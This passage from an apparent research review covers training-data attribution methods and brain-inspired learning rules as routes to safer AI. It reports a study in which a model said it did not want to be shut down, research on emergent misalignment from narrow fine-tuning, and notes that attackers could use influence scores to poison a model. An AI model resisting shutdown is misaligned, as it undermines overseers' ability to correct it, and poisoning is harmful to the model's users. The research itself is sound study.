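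Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining classifiers of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has one lowest point, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86, though they continued training from its trained weights instead of starting again.

The derivation's assumptions hold less well for larger networks. Their loss has flat directions, where H has no inverse, and directions that curve downwards, so the trained weights are not at a minimum. Researchers usually add a constant to the curvature to make the inverse exist, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the resulting estimates approximate something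 other than full retraining, but they argue that this quantity is still good for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They showed that an example's influence fades as training continues, so the estimates predict the results of retraining poorly. But fine-tuning for a few steps on high-influence examples could correct a model's mistakes. A ranking of examples can therefore be useful even if the predicted sizes of their effects are wrong.

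Retraining is a noisy standard for measuring the effect of one document. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models, and the difference between them can be much larger than the document's effect.

### Making the estimate affordable

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* summarises the 2023 study that first worked around this problem and ran influence functions on a model of that size. Earlier studies had used models with at most hundreds of millions of weights.

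The study used an approximation, EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with the product of two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. The method still needs the gradient of every candidate training example, so searching a whole corpus takes roughly as much computation as another pass of training.

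In one of the study's examples, a model said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the training sequences that most influenced this answer shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI systems. This fits the idea that text about AI shapes how an AI behaves, which Tice and colleagues later tested directly. It is weak evidence on its own, because retraining a model of that size to check the influence scores would have been too expensive.

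Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They let the trained weights wander, with each step following the training gradient, adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards their starting point. This produces a sample of nearby models with low loss. The Bayesian influence of an example z on a behaviour φ is then

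−Cov(L(z, θ), φ(θ))

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together across the sample. If the nearby models that do worse on a document about a loyal AI also resist shutdown more often, the document probably helps to prevent resistance. In the three-number example, the covariance again gives an estimate of 2 if the pull back to the start is weak. The method doesn't require inverting a Hessian, but it still estimates the effect of deleting a document by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight.

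EK-FAC takes a lot of computation to set up, but each further query then takes fairly little. The Bayesian method needs no set-up, but it runs the model over every training example and every query at each sampling step. This suits a researcher who has a few questions about a large model or wants to know how individual words influence each other. On the largest language models Kreer and colleagues timed, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC.

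The Bayesian method's accuracy on language models is less certain. Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random subsets of the training data and found that the Bayesian scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC. The scores did worse in a similar test on a very small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They did no retraining at the model sizes where the method is fastest.

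### Concept Influence

All these methods need a behaviour φ to trace, and researchers have usually chosen the loss on one particular answer. This loss represents a trait poorly because its gradient also reflects the answer's other subjects. For example, an answer that maliciously recommends violent revenge might also mention identity checks and privacy law.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a concept. Researchers can often find a direction v in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", for example by comparing the network's activity when it does and doesn't display the trait. The formula is the same as before, but φ is now the strength of the model's activity along v.

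They tested it on emergent misalignment, using four narrow datasets: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Each was mixed half and half with harmless examples. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on each mixture, ranked the examples by influence, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. A language model then judged how evil the retrained model's answers were.

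Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the evil score on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced a worse model than training on everything. On the insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score roughly ten times higher.

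The speed-up of over 20 times that the paper reports belongs to a simplified version, the vector filter. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter simplifies Concept Influence in several steps. The first treats the loss as equally curved in every direction in weight space, which removes the Hessian. The second assumes that changing the weights affects the concept in the same way whatever text the model is reading. The remaining score compares v with the change in the network's activity that a training example calls for. Projection difference approximates this score by comparing the network's activity on the training answer with its activity on the answer the network would have written itself. The vector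 filter omits this comparison and measures only how strongly the example activates v.

The shortcut works when the training data resemble the trait. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where the link between the data and an evil persona is far less direct. Training on thousands of wrong sums can make a model more evil, but the sums themselves don't look evil, so a method that leaves out the effect of training on the weights is unlikely to detect the change. Projection difference also became less reliable than the slower methods on these data. This loss of accuracy under distribution shift is a problem for safety work because developers most need help with data that look harmless.

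The vector filter did best in a more ordinary setting. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are low, so the practical safety gain was modest.

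### Finding and filtering the cause of a bad trait

In Kowal and colleagues' mixtures, half the examples were harmless, so a method could do well just by separating harmless examples from harmful ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a harder case. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it bad, and used influence scores to look for the worst examples. They retrained 12 times with different random seeds for each way of filtering the data, and compared influence scores with WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful text.

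| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| The 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores contain information that the classifier lacks. But removing the worst fifth of this dataset would still leave a badly misaligned model, and even a model trained only on the least influential examples became misaligned.

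When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, and selecting examples with it changed the rate of misalignment about as much as selecting them with influence scores. When people can describe what bad data look like, a classifier takes less compute and is probably good enough. Attribution is more useful when every example looks equally bad, or when nobody suspects the data.

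Influence scores can identify training examples that contribute more to misalignment, but Paulo and colleagues could not work out why those examples mattered more. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. The ranking depended on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education.

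Koh and Liang describe a nearly ideal audit. They trained a simple model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children from the data so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Influence scores identified the four children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

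Anthropic found that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a language model's typical output, but that any single sequence still had little influence. An audit would therefore be more likely to trace a behaviour to a type of document than to a single document.

### Low fidelity and surface overlap

The usual complaint about attribution is that it often gives high scores to the wrong documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, and Kowal and colleagues cite them for the finding that a large score can accompany a negligible change in behaviour.

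Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) ran a controlled test on pretraining, where tracing behaviour to data is hardest. They picked a grammatical construction or a fact and deleted every sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one small model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, the deleted sentences had probably taught it, and a good tracing method should rank them among the most influential.

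For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the same construction. The best figures were 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and, for facts, 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. For facts learned from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Very short fragments, such as a city and a date, also ranked high because of how the researchers scaled the scores.

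BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did better than the influence methods on reflexive sentences, which it found every time. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the rest.

Some of these apparent mistakes are defensible. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the highly ranked grammatical examples that lacked the construction were relevant in this indirect way. Anthropic's comparison of models of different sizes suggests that word overlap matters less in larger ones, though the comparison uses selected examples. Concept Influence also reduces the problem by changing the query. For the answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to clusters of text about legal terms,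 tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

A more basic difficulty is that a behaviour may not trace back to a short list of documents. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences supporting well-documented facts, accuracy on those facts fell only from about 19% to 15% on one corpus and from about 21% to 17% on the other, because the models could often get the answer from other text. The text that shapes a value such as honesty is presumably more scattered through a corpus than the text that supports a fact such as the capital of Poland.

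Different attribution methods also give different answers. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but those that use different kinds agreed little. An auditor could therefore reach a different conclusion just by switching methods, and should want any important finding confirmed by retraining. Retraining is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining, which takes far more compute.

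### Secret data and help to capabilities research

Attribution requires both the model's weights and its training data. Leading developers keep their data private for commercial and legal reasons, and most models with downloadable weights are released without their training data. Outsiders could calculate attribution scores on a model with public weights and data instead, but Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model worked less well on another.

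Secrecy is less of an obstacle for the developer, who has the data and the strongest reason to find the cause of a bad trait before release. To protect the data, a developer could let auditors submit a behaviour and receive scores and a description of the sources instead of the documents themselves. The auditors would have to trust that the developer had searched all the data. Meanwhile, researchers can improve the methods on public pipelines such as Olmo 3.

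Attribution could also speed up AI development, because a developer who knows which examples taught a skill can find more like them. The OpenAssistant experiment is a small example of this, since the filter that lowered the evil score also gave the same instruction-following score with a twentieth of the data. The methods can also help attackers, who could misalign a model by training it on the examples identified as most misaligning. Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter single training images in ways people couldn't notice, which changed an image classifier's predictions on 57% of the test images they targeted.

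Developers already seem to have good commercial reasons to pay for attribution methods that are faster and need less compute, so safety funding would probably add little there. The case for safety funding is stronger for work with less commercial value, such as checking whether attribution scores can trace deception or power-seeking back to training data.

### Adoption so far

None of the training-data experiments in the previous section used influence scores to choose documents. Developers may use attribution privately, but the published work on shaping values has produced its results without it.

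Developers can't yet tell when to trust attribution scores, and this is now a greater obstacle than cost, at least for research on small models. Paulo et al. and Sindlinger et al. both used Bergson, a free software library for attribution. Sindlinger et al.'s whole project took 1,730 processor-hours, or about $3,500 at $2 an hour.

A test like Sindlinger and colleagues' could address this for values. Tice and colleagues have already trained models with and without synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. A researcher could take the answers on which the models differ, calculate influence scores over the training data, and count how many of the synthetic documents rank near the top. If few did, an auditor would have little reason to trust the method to find documents that nobody had planted.

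## Brain-inspired learning rules and the evidence that they make AI safer

The training-data methods in the last two sections all keep backpropagation as the learning rule. Researchers who work on biologically plausible learning rules want to replace it, mostly to understand how the brain learns or to build hardware that uses less energy. The safety argument, which came later, is that a network that learns more like a brain might be harder to fool, forget less, generalise better or be easier to interpret.

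For any of that to happen, a new learning rule has to produce a different and better model than backpropagation would. Many of the rules are unlikely to produce a different model, because their inventors want them to match backpropagation as closely as possible.

### Why backpropagation seems biologically implausible

Take a network with two weights in a row. An input x passes through the weight u to a hidden neuron with activity h = ux, which passes through the weight v to give the output y = vh. If the target is t and the loss is ½(y − t)², the error is e = y − t, and backpropagation changes the weights by

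Δv = −η e h

Δu = −η e v x

The update for v uses the error at the output and the activity of the neuron just before it. The update for u also depends on v, the strength of a different synapse further along. In a large network, errors would have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. Neuroscientists call this requirement the weight transport problem. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023) note in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* that nobody knows of such symmetric connections in the brain.

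*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) describes Dale's law, another constraint besides the need for local signals. It holds that each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to, whereas backpropagation lets a weight switch between the two. *A More Biologically Plausible Local Learning Rule for ANNs* (Gupta, 2020) points out that timing is also a problem, because real synapses respond to the order in which two neurons fire, and that a neuron has no target value to compare its output with.

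Most proposed replacements solve only some of these problems. Many Hebbian rules, for example, are local but still ignore Dale's law.

### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment deals with weight transport by replacing v in the second update with a fixed random number b:

Δu = −η e b x

Feedback alignment can work even when b and v start with opposite signs. Suppose x = 1, t = 1 and b = 1, and the weights start at u = 0 and v = −0.5. The output is 0 and the error is −1. Because v is negative, backpropagation would lower u, but feedback alignment raises it. The hidden activity then becomes positive, so the ordinary update for v raises v until it crosses zero. From then on v has the same sign as b, and the random feedback pushes u in the right direction. With small steps, u ends at about 1.52 and v at about 0.66. Backpropagation takes the same starting weights to about −0.94 and −1.06. Both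 trained networks return their input unchanged, though feedback alignment's weights are positive and backpropagation's are negative.

In a network with many layers, a fixed random matrix B replaces b, and the forward weights need time to align with it. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one image at a time. With feedback alignment, the network began to learn effectively only after about 2,000 images, and the error signals reaching the layers did not point along the true gradients. With direct feedback alignment, a variant that sends the output error straight to every layer through random connections, the network learned faster and more accurately, but still less well than with backpropagation.

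### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In a predictive coding network, each layer's activity h_k has a prediction to match, which the layer below supplies through the weights. The network's energy is the sum of the squared mismatches:

E = ½ Σ ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

When the network is answering a question, every layer matches its prediction and the energy is zero. To train it, researchers push the output towards the target and let all the other activities shift until the energy stops falling. This spreads the mismatch back through the layers. Each weight then changes to reduce the mismatch next to it. For a linear layer, that change is the mismatch times the activity of the neuron below, and a synapse could plausibly detect both.

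Equilibrium propagation is a more general recipe for training any system that settles into a state of low energy, including some electrical circuits. It adds a small multiple β of the loss C to the energy, giving F = E + βC, and compares the weights' effect on F in the settled states with and without the push:

gradient ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂θ with the push − ∂F/∂θ without it]

In a predictive coding network the second term is zero, so one settled state is enough.

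In the two-weight network, the estimate comes close to the true gradient. With u = 1, v = 0.5, x = 1 and t = 1, the output is 0.5 and the true gradient for u is −0.25. When β = 0.1, the hidden activity settles at 1.022 instead of 1, and dividing that mismatch by β gives an estimate of −0.222. Pushing the output away from the target, with β = −0.1, gives −0.286, and the average of the two is −0.254. A smaller push of β = 0.01 also improves the estimate, giving −0.247 without averaging.

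The size and kind of push matter in practice. Older predictive coding methods move the output to the target, or part of the way there, and hold it in place. According to *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026), the resulting updates do not in general follow the gradient of any objective, even when the move is tiny. In the paper's experiments, holding the output in place worked about as well as equilibrium propagation's gentle push on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but significantly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

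### Hebbian learning and reward

Plain Hebbian learning changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Without some limit, strong connections keep getting stronger. As Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024) recount in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, adding a forgetting term fixes this and makes a simple neuron learn the direction in which its inputs vary most. This direction can be a useful feature, but the rule doesn't use any information about whether the network's answers were right.

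Reward can supply that information. In a reward-modulated Hebbian rule, random noise ξ changes the receiving neuron's activity, and the synapse changes by

Δw = η (R − R̄) ξ x

where R is the reward and R̄ is the reward the network usually gets. If the neuron happened to be more active than usual and the result was better than usual, active inputs to that neuron get stronger.

Weight perturbation applies the same idea to the weights themselves. Richards, Pogodin and colleagues, in *Tutorial 1*, part of a course on NeuroAI, show why it estimates the gradient. Nudge a weight by a random amount ψ with variance σ², see how much the loss changes, and update by

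Δw = −η × (change in loss) × ψ/σ²

A small nudge ψ changes the loss by about ψ times the slope. The average of ψ²/σ² is 1, so the average update is −η times the slope, as in gradient descent. In the one-weight shutdown network at w = 0, the slope is 0.1. A nudge of +0.1 raises the loss by 0.01125, and a nudge of −0.1 lowers it by 0.00875. With σ² = 0.01, these nudges give slope estimates of 0.1125 and 0.0875, which average to exactly 0.1.

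Perturbing all the weights at once makes learning noisy, because each synapse receives only the total change in loss. If the slopes are similar in size, the noise in a single trial grows with the square root of the number of weights. For ResNet-50's 23 million weights, it would be about 4,800 times the signal. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) therefore perturbs only the output layer's weights. The hidden layers use a competitive Hebbian rule that responds to the part of the input the layer does not yet account for.

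| Learning rule | Relation to backpropagation's gradient |
|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | A rough approximation that improves as the forward weights align |
| Equilibrium propagation with a small push | Equal in the limit as the push shrinks to zero |
| Predictive coding with the output held in place | In general, not the gradient of any objective |
| Weight perturbation | Equal on average for small nudges, but very noisy |
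| Plain Hebbian learning | None, because it uses no error signal |

The more closely a learning rule approximates the gradient, the less reason there is to expect it to give a model different values. Rules that depart from the gradient could produce a different kind of model, but they also tend to learn less well. A safety case for biologically plausible rules needs to avoid this trade-off, perhaps with a rule that uses the exact gradient in a different way.

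### The same data and objective, with a different answer

In a simple example, a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at (0.1, 0.4), and the only training example pairs the input (1, 1) with a target output of 1. The model's first output is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. Both inputs are 1, so the loss has the same slope with respect to each weight.

Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope from each weight. Equal slopes mean equal additions, and the weights end at (0.35, 0.65). Exponentiated gradient instead multiplies each weight by a factor:

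w ← w × exp(−η × slope × sign of w)

Because the slopes are equal, this rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, doubling them to (0.2, 0.8). Both models output 1 on (1, 1), as the training example requires, but on the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 0.35 and the second 0.2.

Suppose the first input marks an order as coming from the operator, the second marks it as coming through the official channel, and the output is the model's tendency to comply. If the two inputs always occurred together in training, the learning rule and the starting weights, not the data, determine how the model responds when the operator uses another channel.

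Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, explain the difference in terms of distance. In a linear model like this one, each rule ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, but the rules measure distance differently. Gradient descent uses ordinary straight-line distance, by which (0.35, 0.65) is 0.35 from the start and (0.2, 0.8) is 0.41 away. Exponentiated gradient uses a measure based on

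Σ [w log(w/w₀) − w + w₀]

where w₀ is the starting weight. By that measure the order reverses, with (0.2, 0.8) at 0.19 and (0.35, 0.65) at 0.25. A similar result holds for deep networks if training leaves the weights close to where they began, which makes it more relevant to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

The effect disappears if the training data determine the answer. A second training example in which (1, 0) should give 0.3 would take both rules to (0.3, 0.7). The effect also depends on the starting weights, which in a language model come from earlier training. From (0.25, 0.25), both rules reach (0.5, 0.5). If the starting weights were swapped to (0.4, 0.1), gradient descent would give 0.65 for (1, 0), so in this example swapping the starting weights changes the answer more than changing the rule does.

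### Whether exponentiated gradient is brain-like

*Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* (Cornford et al., 2025) argues that the exponentiated gradient rule describes the brain better than gradient descent does, though Kivinen and Warmuth proposed the rule in 1997 for machine learning. The rule multiplies each weight by a positive factor, which can never change the weight's sign, so it respects Dale's law. It also produces log-normal weights, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, so a few connections are far stronger than the rest. Neuroscientists have found such distributions in several brain areas. Cornford and colleagues report that the rule learns as powerfully as gradient descent, and does better when only a few inputs are relevant or when connections are removed.

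Pogodin and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They separate the signal that assigns credit to a synapse from the way the synapse responds to it. Exponentiated gradient changes only the response, so it still needs a gradient. If backpropagation supplies that gradient, the weight transport problem remains.

The biological evidence is also indirect. Synapses in the auditory cortex of rodents seem to change by multiplication, but researchers recorded those changes without training the animals on a task, and a more recent study of synapse strengths found a distribution with two peaks even on a logarithmic scale. Log-normal weights don't point to one learning rule either. When Inoue and colleagues trained a network with backpropagation and only barred negative weights, a log-normal curve fitted its weights closely too. Pogodin and colleagues propose a sharper test, which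 compares the weights before and after learning to find the measure of distance that makes the changes look most like a bell curve.

Whether the brain uses this rule may not matter much for AI. In *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already built a multiplicative version of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, and reported that it could train the leading architectures of the time. A developer who thought multiplicative updates generalised more safely could try them without solving any problem in neuroscience.

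### How far the rules scale

Equilibrium propagation has recently made the clearest progress. Kerjan and colleagues used it to train a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same architecture trained with backpropagation. For the top prediction alone, the error rates were 33.81% and 32.35%. The network's top-five error is slightly lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012. Kerjan and colleagues believe they are the first to train a predictive coding network, or to use equilibrium propagation, at this scale.

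In their smaller experiments on the shrunken ImageNet, switching from squared error to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, lowered the top-five error from about 56% to about 37%. Switching between backpropagation and equilibrium propagation changed it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Batch size and starting weights also mattered more than the choice between the two rules. These results are expected when a rule approximates the gradient well, and they support the earlier point that the objective can matter more than the learning rule.

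Network depth is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports a network with 15 hidden layers that comes close to the performance of networks trained with backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small images. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes stable training at more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. It adds that nobody knows whether predictive coding can train standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Kerjan and colleagues have since trained an energy-based variant of the transformer with equilibrium propagation. Work on image generation is still small in scale. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies equilibrium propagation at the scale of CIFAR, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

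Direct feedback alignment has been easier to apply to language. Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, found that it performed close to backpropagation on several kinds of network, with a larger gap in transformers. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) compares the two rules on transformers with 60 million to 500 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used direct feedback alignment on optical hardware to train a language transformer on film dialogue. The largest model in the 2022 comparison is a small fraction of the size of the Olmo 3 reasoning model.

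Hebbian methods have also been applied to ImageNet, according to Ravichandran and colleagues, but the rules least like backpropagation have mostly been tested in small experiments. Inoue and colleagues' networks with two hidden layers reached 97.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.5% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with one hidden layer reached 46%, compared with 55% for backpropagation.

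Efficiency is a separate problem from accuracy. Equilibrium propagation has to let the network settle for every training example, which takes extra computation on ordinary processors. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* concludes that the method will need different hardware to compete with backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues at the hardware company Rain AI think the main difficulty in training physical devices may lie with the devices themselves, and say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on them.

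### Resistance to adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and usually causes more errors. A safety monitor that fails under such attacks is of little use against a determined attacker, so improving robustness is probably the most direct way for a learning rule to make AI safer.

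Inoue and colleagues report the strongest result. Their main network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. Under a 40-step projected gradient attack, its accuracy stayed stable for pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell steadily. A matching network trained with backpropagation lost accuracy sharply under both kinds of attack. The researchers attribute the difference to the features each network learned. Backpropagation strengthened connections at the edges of the digits, where the classes differ most, while their rule strengthened connections to central features that many versions of a digit share.

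The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers barred negative weights in both networks, which suits their rule and handicaps backpropagation. With one hidden layer, the restriction cut backpropagation's accuracy on digits from 98.3% to 94.5%. With ten hidden layers and the same restriction, backpropagation scored 11.4%, close to guessing, while the Hebbian network scored 91.3%. Ordinary networks aren't restricted this way, so the result doesn't show that the Hebbian rule would beat normal backpropagation. Second, both attacks use the network's own gradients. Such attacks can fail because the gradients are uninformative, and an attacker who searches in some other way could still succeed.

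Gupta's earlier and even smaller experiment had a similar result. Networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons learned to tell pairs of digits apart using a rule based on spike timing. In most cases they resisted the fast gradient sign method better than networks trained with backpropagation, but they were slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

Brain-inspired methods can make a network more robust without changing its learning rule. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that other biologically inspired defences are stronger than theirs. One of these changes the network's architecture to copy the way a neuron's branches saturate when they receive too much input, but still uses ordinary gradient-based training. A funder who wanted robust classifiers could therefore support it without supporting new learning rules.

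### Better and worse generalisation

The main evidence for better generalisation comes from tests of learning from few examples. In the same study, Inoue and colleagues' network reached 45–55% accuracy after one labelled example of each class, which was better than backpropagation. An older Hebbian method reached only 10–20%, so the advantage does not extend to Hebbian learning in general. Both comparison methods were again restricted to non-negative weights. Specialised methods for learning from few examples still do better.

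Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum say feedback alignment performs poorly when data are limited or arrive one example at a time, as they often do when animals learn. They used a second round of optimisation to find extra terms for the update, and the resulting rule learned faster from only 250 examples. A biologically plausible rule can therefore generalise badly in its simplest form and improve with tuning, much as backpropagation did.

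The most worrying result is from *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a language model with a brain-inspired architecture and describes a preliminary test of training it without backpropagation through time. That procedure sends error information back through all of a network's earlier steps, and it is hard to imagine a synapse doing this. Without it, the model could still predict text to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. Its loss on English text was between 0.75 and 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for an English-only model trained with full backpropagation, so having the same passage in another language no longer gave it any advantage.

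The developers had not adapted the model to this kind of training, and better versions might recover the ability. But if a model learns about honesty mainly from English text, that training will help in other languages only if the model's concepts carry over to them. A learning rule that keeps each connection's information local could make such shared concepts harder to form, and a developer who tested only fluency in one language might not notice the problem.

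### Forgetting and interpretability

A network forgets when new training overwrites what it learned earlier, and this can erode safety training. Maini and colleagues' models, for example, complied with harmful requests more often after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. A learning rule that protected old knowledge could make safety training last longer.

The biological argument is that animals keep learning throughout life without losing most of what they know. Inoue and colleagues list continuous adaptation among the abilities that backpropagation fails to reproduce, but their experiments measure accuracy, robustness and learning from few examples. Cornford and colleagues' pruning result concerns the effect of losing connections, which is different from the forgetting that learning a new task can cause.

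The mathematics doesn't clearly favour brain-like rules either. Pogodin and colleagues calculate that exponentiated gradient would typically make smaller changes than gradient descent for the same starting weights and amount of data. Smaller changes might protect earlier learning, but exponentiated gradient concentrates them in the weights that are already large. In the two-input example, it moved the larger weight by 0.4 and the smaller by 0.1, while gradient descent moved both by 0.25. If the large weights hold most of what the network has learned, multiplicative updates could overwrite more of it. A useful test would give two copies of a safety-trained model the same harmless fine-tuning under different rules, stop when both had learned the new task equally well, and compare how often they refused harmful requests.

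The case that brain-inspired learning rules make AI more interpretable is mostly theoretical. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that the inner workings of networks trained by backpropagation are hard to analyse. In an energy-based memory network, by contrast, each stored pattern is a low point in the energy, and the network recalls the pattern by settling into that point. Researchers can use the energy function to prove that the network is stable.

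But the benefit comes from the type of network, and it may not carry over to the versions that scale best. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains that a trained predictive coding network gives the same answers as an ordinary feedforward network with the same weights, and uses this equivalence to switch a model between the two training methods. Someone looking for a deceptive plan inside the finished network would be examining the same kind of network in either case.

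Sparse weights might also make a network easier to interpret, because fewer connections contribute to each answer. About 90% of the weights in Inoue and colleagues' network were zero. The share was about the same in the network they trained with backpropagation and no negative weights, so the learning rule doesn't explain the sparsity.

### Honesty, values and goals

None of the experiments described here tests whether a learning rule makes a model more honest, gives it better values or changes which goal it pursues. Most of them use image classifiers, for which honesty has no obvious meaning. The transformer comparisons and the training test in *The Dragon Hatchling* measure how well a model predicts text. Robustness and learning from few examples are useful, but a model could have both and still deceive its developers.

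Researchers could build on the exponentiated-gradient example with a direct test, repeating Baines and colleagues' charter experiment with two copies of one model and training one with gradient descent and the other with multiplicative updates. They would match the copies' scores on cases where the charter and the lowest price favor the same choice, then test them on cases where the two conflict. They would need several runs of each, and a comparison with ordinary changes such as a different learning rate, because those can also change the solution that training reaches.

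Such an experiment would isolate the learning rule's effect where it is most likely to matter, since fine-tuning tends to leave the weights near their starting point and the data would not determine the answer. The researchers could then add a few examples that distinguish the two motives. In Baines and colleagues' study, a small share of such examples reversed most of the model's choices. If a similar share removed the difference between the two learning rules, a developer who wanted a model to have a particular goal would do better to write those examples than to change the rule.

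## Does training data outweigh the learning rule?

The case for spending on data instead of learning rules rests on four premises:

1. Training data explain most of the differences in how models represent the world.
2. Whatever explains differences in representations also explains differences in values.
3. This stays true across the learning rules that developers are likely to use.
4. Money and effort should go to whatever has the larger effect.

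Data dominance is true if representations and values both follow the training data under every likely learning rule. It is a reason to spend more on training-data methods only if research effort should also go to whichever factor has the larger effect. No published experiment tests the whole argument or directly compares the two research programmes. The most direct evidence concerns representations, because researchers can compare hundreds of trained image networks with people and with brains.

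### What shapes a network's representations

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compares neural networks with people on a test that involves looking at pictures of three objects and picking the odd one out. The human data were 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures that produced the most similar internal activity and counted the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model could match them only about 67% of the time.

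The researchers could then compare networks that differed mainly in one respect:

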